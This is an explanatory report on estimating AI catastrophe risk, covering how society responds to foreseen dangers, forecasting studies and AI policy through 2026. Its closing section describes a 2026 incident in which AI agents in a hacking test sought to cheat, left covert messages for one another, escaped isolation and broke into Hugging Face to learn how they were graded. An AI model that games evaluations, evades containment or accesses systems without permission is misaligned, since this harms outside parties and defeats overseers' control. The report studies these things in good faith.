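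The product is about 5 percent. Setting the three premises that depend on society to 100 percent raises it to about 25 percent. These are the second, fourth and fifth premises, that people will want such systems, deploy ones that do great damage, and fail to stop them. The product goes no higher because Carlsmith is unsure whether the technology will arrive by 2070 and whether alignment will be so hard. If those two technical premises are certain instead and the others keep their original values, the product is about 20 percent.

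On Carlsmith's figures, pessimism about society and pessimism about technology have roughly equal effects on the probability of catastrophe. The comparison is inexact because the fifth premise depends on how powerful the systems are as well as on how well people respond. It still counts against the idea that the argument depends on only one of them, at least for someone who starts with moderate estimates for both.

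Carlsmith's later revision to more than 10 percent could have come from modest changes to several premises. Raising the first five to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 percent doubles the result to just over 10 percent. No premise moves by more than 12 points, and few people could say with confidence whether the old or new estimate for any single premise was more accurate.

### Four chances to survive

In Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's model, catastrophe happens only if four protections fail in turn: a scientific barrier, a ban, alignment and oversight. They compare this to tossing four biased coins, where a single head is enough to save everyone. Of the four protections, only the ban, which they call a cultural plateau, is clearly social.

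The paper calculates p(doom) for five imaginary people. The number for each protection is its chance of success if the earlier ones have failed. The last column is calculated from the same figures, with the chance of a ban set to zero.

| Person | Barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) | P(doom) with no ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
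| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% | 12.5% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% | 27% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% | 68.4% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% | 72.9% |

If new evidence makes a ban 10 percentage points more likely, the pessimist's p(doom) falls by about 7 points, the alignment fan's by less than 3, and the strong optimist's hardly at all. In this model, a higher chance of a ban lowers p(doom) most for people who expect the technical protections to fail.

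In the earlier example, by contrast, a strong response made the least difference when alignment was extremely hard. That response was a slowdown, which gives researchers more time but helps little if they would fail anyway. A ban that holds removes the need to solve alignment, so it is worth most to people who think nobody can solve it. MIRI can therefore believe that most government action is nearly useless and still lobby governments for a ban.

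Correlation between alignment and oversight also matters. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that conflict between AI systems and humanity would make both harder. Their use of conditional probabilities accounts for this in principle, but a reader filling in the numbers has to remember that the probability for oversight assumes alignment has already failed. Someone who rates oversight highly in general should probably rate it lower in that case.

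The success of one protection can also make another less likely to succeed. In one of their scenarios, a safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and a later system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. A model that varies the four chances separately would miss this effect. They note that its size is hard to estimate, and they don't conclude that engineers should let accidents happen.

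They consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable, given the difficulties each protection faces. For example, someone who gives the barrier and the ban a combined 50 percent chance, and wants to keep p(doom) below 5 percent, has to believe that alignment or oversight would succeed more than 90 percent of the time if those failed. They admit that there may be other routes to survival besides these four. For instance, humanity might survive because rival misaligned AIs hold one another in check.

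### Estimates by political will

Forecasts that estimate the risk separately for each level of response match the formula most closely. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) describes five levels of political will. In Plan A, strong international cooperation provides about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses a lead of two to nine months, and in Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. In Plan E, almost nobody works to reduce the risk. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, rising to 75 percent under Plan E.

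Anyone who accepts a risk of 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E must put the overall risk between those figures, however pessimistic they are about politics. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 0.68 points, a large effect for a social change. Greenblatt nevertheless favored working mainly on Plans C and D. The value of working on a plan also depends on how likely the plan is and how much extra effort can improve it, so the plan with the lowest risk isn't automatically the best choice for a campaigner.

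In 2026 Greenblatt and five other authors wrote a longer version of the exercise, *AI 2040*, for the AI Futures Project, a US nonprofit that forecasts AI progress. The scenario describes a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, also called Plan A. *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction.

They estimate the probabilities separately, in a supplement by Eli Lifland. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide to the project, reproduces the figures. The risks below are Lifland's own estimates if each plan begins in early 2029, converted from chances of avoiding a takeover. The probabilities that each plan happens are given as ranges covering the estimates of five of the authors.

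| Response | Risk of misaligned takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 28% | 3–15% |
| B: the US sabotages China's program and spends the lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation buys some time | 55% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends part of its lead on safety | 60% | 10–20% |
| D: a race at nearly full speed | 75% | 25–50% |

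Every column depends partly on societal response, and the last depends on it entirely. Taking the middle of each range, and rescaling because the five plans leave out possibilities such as a complete shutdown, gives an overall takeover risk of about 61 percent. No author published that number, and it combines five people's views of the politics with one person's view of the risks. It is useful mainly for testing how changes in the inputs affect the total. For example, moving all of Plan D's probability to Plan A would lower the total to about 41 percent.

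Lifland's estimates for the best and worst responses differ by 47 points. The authors disagree almost as much about a single response. Hamamoto reports that under Plan D, their estimates of the chance of avoiding takeover run from 10 percent (Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project) to 55 percent (Greenblatt). The two could agree exactly on what the US and Chinese governments will do and still be 45 points apart. Under Plan A, the authors' estimates all lie between 70 and 81 percent.

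The technical disagreement is large if people race and small if they slow down. This makes sense if extra time compensates for alignment being hard, since optimists about alignment need that time less. It also means that people who disagree about alignment can support the same policy. The narrow range of estimates under a slowdown is less reassuring as evidence, because six co-authors who spent a year designing a plan together may have come to overlook the same flaws in it.

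A table with one row per plan may understate the value of a plan that tends to lead to a better one. Soares gives an example in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), a collection by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, though he wasn't writing about the table. He doubts that Plan A would work as written, and thinks people working with AIs on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. But the attempt might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut everything down, which he thinks has a chance of working. In the formula, r therefore has to be a whole course of events, including what people do after the first plan disappoints them.

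The same collection includes the first reaction of Marius Hobbhahn, the safety researcher whose story Schubert had criticized. Hobbhahn's reaction was that "too many low probability things have to go right". He first took this to mean the plan was unrealistic, then decided it showed how hard the problem was. Both can be true, because a plan may be the best one available and still have a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening.

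### How much weight the numbers can bear

Forecasters can use these tables to update their estimates in response to news. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for an international effort to pace AI development. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that Kokotajlo responded by becoming considerably more hopeful about the better plans. This raised his overall estimate of the chance of human survival by a single-digit number of percentage points. Lifland's figures imply a change of the same size, since moving 10 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A cuts the takeover risk by 4.7 points. Someone who thought alignment was nearly impossible would have changed their estimate much less after reading the same letter.

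Decompositions also help expose assumptions. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. In 76 percent of cases, the argument relied on at least one premise that the speaker hadn't stated. Speakers almost always stated their forecasts but left about a third of their causal claims implicit. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about current facts. One podcast may not represent the whole debate, but the argument "governments will regulate, so we'll be fine" has the same gap. It states a forecast but omits the claim about what regulation would do.

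But writing a premise down doesn't supply evidence for it. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy's instructions to reviewers of Carlsmith's report, described the task as giving rough subjective probabilities to imprecisely defined claims. Open Philanthropy wanted a loose sense of what each reviewer thought, and preferred even rough numbers to words like "plausible". Asking for numbers is sensible for that purpose, but the answers are too rough to justify arguing about whether the probability is 5 percent or 8. Lifland, too, has little confidence in the exact figures and much more in the ranking that puts Plan A well ahead of Plans B to D.

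Disagreements about individual probabilities become much larger when those probabilities are multiplied. In the table of four protections, the strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine on the probability that each protection fails. Multiplying the four probabilities gives p(doom) estimates that differ by a factor of more than 6,500.

Differing definitions also make the estimates hard to compare. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, puts the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20 percent, slightly higher than the range in the supplement. Kokotajlo cites about a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if Plan A happens. Greenblatt's 2025 figure for takeover under a plan with the same name was 7 percent, and Lifland's is 28 percent. Some of the difference is real disagreement, but "catastrophe"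 and "takeover" are different events, and the two Plan As last for different lengths of time. Avoiding takeover also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Lifland gives Plan A a 72 percent chance of avoiding misaligned takeover but only a 42 percent chance of a great future.

The project has also run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and the AIs. About ten began with the United States and China already interested in a deal, and on average these went much better. The exercises are a reasonable way to improve the list of responses, since they may turn up moves that a lone forecaster would miss. They can't fill in the other half of the formula because, as Kokotajlo explains to 80,000 Hours, whether humanity survives a race often depends on whether the person playing the AIs has decided that they are aligned.

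## Whether societies act in time, and whether this can be forecast

Any estimate of how people will respond to AGI relies on some view of how they have responded to other dangers. Stefan Schubert's argument about sleepwalk bias draws on disasters that people foresaw and averted. Critics cite disasters that people could have foreseen but let happen. Both kinds of cases are real, so it helps to examine how they differed.

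### Five cases

The Y2K bug arose because programmers had saved memory by storing only the last two digits of each year, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this in the 1970s, but hardly anyone acted for two decades. In the late 1990s companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, about $100 billion in the United States alone by the Commerce Department's estimate. Little went wrong when 2000 arrived. People still argue about how much the repairs achieved, because countries that had prepared late, such as Italy, also had few failures. Those countries may have benefited from software that foreign suppliers had already fixed, or the danger may have been smaller than people had warned.

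In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. Manufacturers called this speculative, but the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs within about a decade. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. The ozone layer is slowly recovering, though the Antarctic hole will probably last until the 2060s.

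Epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for decades before COVID-19. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by preparedness, with the United States first and Britain second. Both then reacted slowly and had some of the highest death rates among rich countries. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS in 2003, began checking passengers from Wuhan on the last day of 2019 and recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020. But by April 2020 governments had told more than half of humanity to stay at home, which almost nobody had predicted. Britain approved a vaccine that December. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in its first two years.

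In 1979, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, which is still close to the best estimate. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous warming, but annual emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than 60 percent. The response has achieved something, though. Government subsidies helped make solar panels about 90 percent cheaper in the 2010s, and the most extreme warming scenarios now look less likely than before.

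July 1914 is the clearest failure to act in time. An assassin killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary on June 28, and the great powers had about five weeks to avoid a general war. In 1898 the Warsaw banker Ivan Bloch had predicted that such a war would become a stalemate, with entrenched soldiers shooting down anyone who attacked. Britain's foreign secretary proposed a conference to settle the crisis, but each army's plans depended on mobilizing before its enemies did, so waiting seemed more dangerous than acting. The war killed about nine million soldiers.

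### Schubert's five conditions

After readers of *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* raised counterexamples like these, Schubert added a list of conditions. He thought people are more likely to sleepwalk into a disaster if they don't notice it in time, because it arrives too fast for them to react, is hard to see coming, or more immediate concerns take their attention. His other conditions can stop people from acting even after they notice. Conflict or free-riding may block cooperation, and the problem may turn out to be technically harder than anyone first thought.

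Schubert's examples were the financial crisis and possibly AGI for poor visibility, climate change for low salience and free-riding, and the First World War for conflict. The other ratings in this table are rough judgments.

| Case | Too fast? | Hard to see? | Low salience? | Conflict or free-riding? | Harder than expected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K bug | No | No | Until the mid-1990s | Little | No | Averted |
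| Ozone depletion | No | At first | No | Some | No, easier | Mostly averted |
| COVID-19 | Yes | For some weeks | Before 2020 | Some | Containment yes, vaccines no | Partly limited |
| Climate change | No | No | Yes | A great deal | In part | Partly limited |
| July 1914 | In the last week | In part | Until late July | A great deal | Not a technical problem | Not averted |
| AGI | Disputed | In part | Less than before | A great deal | Disputed | Unknown |

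Conflict and free-riding seem to explain a lot of the variation in this small set of cases. A company that repaired its own computers before 2000 got most of the benefit itself, while a country that burned less coal bore the whole cost and shared the benefit with everyone. CFCs raised the same problem as coal, and the Montreal Protocol dealt with it by restricting trade with countries that didn't join and, from 1990, by paying poorer countries to switch to substitutes.

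These ratings rely on hindsight. In 1975 nobody could have been sure that chemists would find affordable substitutes for CFCs. A forecaster can't know whether an unsolved problem will turn out harder than expected, and Rob Bensinger's pessimism about AGI depends mainly on that condition.

Conflict makes a timely response to AGI harder, because companies are racing one another and the United States is racing China. More hopefully, only a few companies build the most capable systems, which makes a rule easier to enforce, as it was for ozone when a few chemical companies made most of the CFCs. But those companies could sell substitutes for CFCs, and an AI company that gave up AGI would have nothing comparable to sell. The danger is also only partly visible, since anyone can watch AI become more capable but even experts struggle to observe a model's goals.

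Someone who expects AI to go from useful to uncontrollable in a few weeks will find July 1914 the better comparison, while someone who expects ten years of steadily worsening incidents may prefer ozone. They can't determine which expectation is right from the historical cases, because speed and technical difficulty are both questions about the technology.

Schubert guessed that people don't distinguish enough between situations where sleepwalking is plausible and those where it isn't. If so, they would be too hopeful about some dangers and too gloomy about others, though he thought they were more often too gloomy. He advised carefully estimating how much sleepwalking to expect for each existential risk.

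### The missing sample

Nobody has a representative sample of predicted disasters, so nobody knows how often societies act in time. People remember warnings that came dramatically true and a few famous false alarms, but forget most of the rest.

Even a complete list would be hard to interpret. Suppose experts gave 100 serious warnings: 60 about dangers that were never real, 30 about real dangers that people averted, and 10 about real dangers that came to pass. Counting every disaster that didn't happen as a success gives a success rate of 90 percent, while counting only the real dangers gives 75 percent. Calculating the second figure requires deciding which dangers were real, and Y2K shows that this can still be hard after more than twenty-five years.

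Commenters on Schubert's essay ran into the same difficulty. One listed overpopulation, nuclear war and the exhaustion of oil as slow-moving disasters that humanity had avoided. Another asked how many of them had ever really been on the way. A third denied that the Cold War counted as a success, since it involved several near-launches and ended when the Soviet Union unexpectedly collapsed. The commenters also disagreed about whether climate change was a disaster that had already happened.

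Testing for sleepwalk bias also requires a record of what people expected beforehand. One commenter proposed an opposite bias, in which people wrongly trust somebody to act sensibly. The commenter's examples were the First World War, Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis. Schubert replied that it wasn't clear whether these were mistaken predictions or only cases of sleepwalking. At least two seem to be both. Investors in London showed little alarm until the last week of July 1914, and before 2008 many traders took large risks because they believed central banks had learned to prevent severe recessions.

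Human extinction can't appear in any such sample, because nobody would be left to record it. People looking back will always find that humanity has survived every danger so far, even if some were serious.

### No fire alarm

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that there will be no clear sign that settles the argument about AGI and makes it possible to act together, although some people expect one. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even once the smoke made them cough.

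Yudkowsky attributes the students' behavior more to fear of looking foolish than to uncertainty about the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels embarrassed about leaving. He thinks AI progress will produce only evidence like the smoke, which people can always explain away.

He also argues that experts can't tell when a breakthrough is near. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. One commenter compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Just before the successful roll, the player still reasonably expects to need twenty more.

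Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, most of whom agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 researchers. Most were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and gave even odds of it happening within 121 years. A random subset was asked about every task instead, and gave even odds within 44 years. Yudkowsky took the gap as evidence that the researchers had no real model of future progress. A commenter suggested, more mildly, that the first group had just estimated dates for automating a series of easier jobs and wanted to be consistent.

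The claim that no milestone would count as an alarm has held up well. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as tasks that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI has since mastered them without most people concluding that AGI was near. The page gives a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad as a hypothetical example of an alarm. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, and people still disagreed about AGI.

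But the essay is about when researchers should start work on alignment, and its conclusion applies only partly to governments. The United States restricted CFCs while manufacturers were still disputing the science, so a government can act without an agreed alarm. Embarrassment can also wear off gradually. The actors in the experiment all stayed calm, whereas many eminent AI researchers have said publicly that they are afraid. Each one who does so makes it easier for the next person to agree. Another commenter pointed out that people leave when they hear a fire alarm partly because they had fire drills at school. Governments could similarly agree in advance on what they would do if AI passed a particular test, although they would have to agree on the test.

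### Whether a warning shot would help

A warning shot shows that AI is dangerous, while a fire alarm would show that AGI is close. An AI that tried to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot even if AGI were decades away.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that people would make good use of the warning from a visible AI disaster. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI able to kill everyone wouldn't make a clumsy attempt first. A visible disaster would therefore almost certainly come from a weaker system, and people could blame it on something other than the pursuit of superintelligence. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might say that they urgently needed to build better AI to defend against pandemics. They add that early signs, such as occasional escape attempts in contrived tests, tend not to be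 alarming, and that by the time an AI makes a more competent attempt, the problem seems familiar.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main historical example is COVID-19. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance of this should have led governments to ban gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, which few scientists do and which has brought little benefit. In August 2025 the research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. The subject had also become more politicized than before the pandemic.

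They contrast this with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft, so they could work out the probable cause and change the design. When an AI model misbehaves, its developers retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, usually without learning what went wrong inside it. On this view, AI developers might learn little from a warning shot, even if it frightened them.

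Other shocks have led to better responses, however, so one poor response doesn't establish a rule. SARS left Taiwan far better prepared for the next coronavirus. In 1962 the US Congress tightened drug regulation after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, nearly all of them in other countries. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill before Congress, which fits another of Yudkowsky and Soares's points, that a shock mostly helps people who have prepared for it. Their example is the invasion of Iraq. Officials who already wanted to overthrow its government used the September 11 attacks as an opportunity to do so, although Iraq had little or nothing to do with the attacks.

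A shock can also push people toward the danger. The Soviet satellite Sputnik frightened Americans in 1957, and within a year Congress approved a large increase in spending on science education. If Americans blamed China for an AI incident, the United States might similarly speed up its AI development.

### Acting before a disaster

David Krueger, who described the "ditch of danger", argued in 2026 that people who expect governments to act only after a catastrophe are comparing AI with the wrong things. He says politicians could wait with most hazards because their own lives weren't clearly at risk, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them, and there might be no smaller disaster first. He therefore compares AI with war and nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments grasped before anyone had detonated one. He thinks most people care about the danger but aren't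 paying attention or don't understand it, and that this can be fixed. In his experience, concern has spread very fast since the start of 2026. He also thinks job losses might create the political will to stop AI even if no AI has escaped human control.

The nuclear comparison supports only part of this. Once American and British leaders grasped what an atomic bomb could do, they built one. As Krueger notes, the United States and the Soviet Union both said after the war that they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they couldn't agree on the details. By the mid-1980s the world had more than 60,000 warheads. Some of the most important restraint came after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was much like a warning shot. Washington and Moscow set up their direct line and signed the first test-ban treaty the following year.

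July 1914 is a harder case for Krueger's argument. The emperors of Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary had a great deal to lose from a general war. All three dynasties fell, and the Bolsheviks shot the tsar and his family. Personal danger didn't hold these rulers back, because each hoped to win or thought backing down would be worse. Leaders will be more cautious about AGI if they believe it would kill them whoever built it, but they have a reason to go faster if they believe only the loser of the race will suffer.

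A reader who replied to Krueger doubted that logic would persuade many people, arguing that most beliefs of this kind are emotional and change only when something visceral happens. The reader thought a vivid fictional scenario might be enough. The 1983 television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear attack on Kansas, is a partial precedent. President Reagan wrote in his diary that it had left him greatly depressed, and four years later he signed a treaty that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles, though the film was at most one influence among many.

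### Whether society or alignment is easier to forecast

Dustin Moskovitz considers society the unpredictable part of the problem, whereas Bensinger, in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*, points to how much data there is on the way nations behave. But plentiful data doesn't guarantee good forecasts. The experts who ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness had detailed information on 195 countries. People also draw opposite lessons from COVID-19. Yudkowsky cites it against hopeful political scenarios, although the lockdowns surprised even him. The pandemic is evidence that governments can waste their best chance to act, and also that they can do within weeks what had looked politically impossible.

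Individual leaders make forecasting even harder. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes the writer Casey Mock's complaint that people who predict AI catastrophe treat politics as stable and assume leaders will respond sensibly to careful arguments. Mock thinks they leave out bad faith, impulsiveness and petty rivalries. This is a fair objection to a detailed scenario in which particular officials make particular deals. It has less force against Bensinger, who predicts only that nothing extraordinary will happen. He would see impulsive leaders as another reason to expect that.

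Moskovitz seems right about details such as which law will pass and when. Bensinger has a better case on broad patterns, such as how hard it is for rival powers to cooperate. Forecasters can also learn from their mistakes in politics, where events test forecasts every year, whereas nobody can yet check a forecast about aligning superintelligence.

### How forecasters have done

The largest study of forecasts about human extinction is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular risks, and the rest were "superforecasters", who have strong records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. From June to October they made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another, with cash prizes for success. Few changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting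 Existential Risks”*. The median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent.

Such small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the researchers surveyed the public separately, people who answered in odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's staff thought the experts and superforecasters were less susceptible, but nobody had tested them. The sample of experts was also unusual, since 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meeting and about half of those who signed up dropped out.

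By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI and overestimated climate technology. Superforecasters gave an AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. The two groups expected machines to remove 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

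On these questions, a dangerous technology advanced faster than forecasters expected, and a remedy for a different danger advanced more slowly than they expected. If the same happened with AI and AI safety, Schubert's optimism would be misplaced. But the sample is tiny, and a question about carbon-removal machines is weak evidence of how governments behave in an emergency.

Over two or three years, the skilled individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Extending trends, which Schubert complains is all that forecasters do, therefore worked at least as well as their judgment. The institute notes that many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. Such questions were an easy test for the rules, which would have done badly in March 2020.

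Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risk, so neither optimists nor pessimists about extinction can yet cite a better forecasting record in this group.

In a smaller study in April and May 2023, researchers looked for the causes of the disagreement by having eleven people who were worried about AI argue for eight weeks with eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. The skeptics typically spent 80 hours on it and the worried group 31. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of the disagreement.

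The institute found that the groups' expectations differed mainly on when AI would far surpass humans, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how adequately society would respond. Only the last is mainly about society. The worried group most wanted to know how alignment research would turn out, while the skeptics wanted to see whether AI would develop lethal technologies or seek power.

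*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the full report by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, contains some evidence that favors Schubert. Six of the eleven worried participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to react. One of the three went from 60 to 30 percent. Another, who went from 21 to 18 percent, said of regulation that "I did not really include this as part of my original model". Schubert had described this omission seven years earlier, and this participant made it despite being chosen for their knowledge of the subject. Three people are too few to show how common the omission is, and two of the three made only small changes.

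Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored more recent forecasts, covering the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, AI researchers had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although full validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd was more bullish than most but had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at only 7 percent.

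Forecasts about the economy did better. Most forecasters, including Todd, had expected no large effects on GDP or employment by this point, and there were none. So the technology surprised people over these 18 months more than its economic effects did, which is roughly the reverse of what Moskovitz's remark would suggest. But a forecast of no large effect is easy to get right until a large effect occurs. Economic effects also differ from political ones, and Todd's results don't include forecasts of what governments would do.

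None of these studies has yet tested a forecast of how hard alignment is. Most of the questions from the 2023 study will resolve by 2030, and one of the most informative is related to that difficulty: whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group will find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. The worried group would become less worried if years passed without such a finding. Even so, the researchers calculated that the answer would be expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two sides.

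## How companies, governments and the public have responded to AI risk

Some predictions about society's response to AI are now old enough to check. Matthew Barnett wrote in 2023 that governments would regulate AI more strictly as it became more powerful. Marius Hobbhahn's 2022 story described a public that soon forgot each alarming incident. Nobody has yet had to respond to an AI able to take over, so events up to December 2026 test only the early part of these predictions.

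People who worry about AI don't always support a particular measure, and measures with support don't always become binding rules. Even a binding rule may do little about the risk of AGI catastrophe. For example, a law that makes companies publish their safety plans won't help much if the plans don't work.

### Gains and reversals before the summer of 2026

Barnett drew most of his evidence from 2023. That March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading company stopped. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults the same month, 61 percent agreed that AI could threaten humanity's future and 22 percent disagreed. In October,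 President Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report large training runs to the government and share the results of their safety tests.

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett predicted that rules would become stricter and wider in scope as capabilities grew and more people feared losing control of AI. He saw Biden's executive order on AI as a clear sign that society was addressing the risk. But federal rules first became looser. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, and because it was an executive order, he could do so without a vote in Congress.

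States moved in the other direction, and by 2026 California, New York and Illinois all had safety laws for the most advanced models. Trump had tried to discourage such laws in December 2025 with an order directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state rules and consider withholding funds. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes objections from governors and lawmakers of both parties.

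In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The change is understandable, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers and researchers to its rivals without making the world much safer. It also means that the voluntary 2023 promise was weak evidence of what the company would do three years later.

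Anthropic had given up on pausing alone, but in June 2026 it made a nonbinding appeal for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (work on the most advanced models) so that institutions and alignment research could keep up. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that Anthropic had filed to go public that same week. The year before, more than 50,000 people had signed a stronger statement, also nonbinding, organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The signers included five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

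### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had left off many of the safeguards it applies to its public products to see the models' full ability. Some of the models got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

In the test, ExploitGym, a model receives a program with a known flaw and has to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each work through a task over many steps, and intended to keep them offline and isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were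 among those 198.

The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. They worked out how to leave one another messages on an internal server and how to reach the internet through it. In July, OpenAI first said the agents had attacked Hugging Face to get the test answers. Outside investigators later concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was graded. Most already had their answers but wrongly inferred that the grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

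| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| July 4–5 | Heavy use by agents crashes the server. Security staff begin repairs that also erase the message board, but don't grasp what it means |
| July 8 | With testing under way again, agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–12 | Agents break into Hugging Face and extend their access |
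| July 16 | Hugging Face, which has detected and contained the intrusion, announces it publicly |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity on the company's own network |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects this activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face announced it. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, Hugging Face knew at first that an AI agent was responsible but not which model powered it. Hugging Face went to law enforcement before OpenAI connected the breach to its model.

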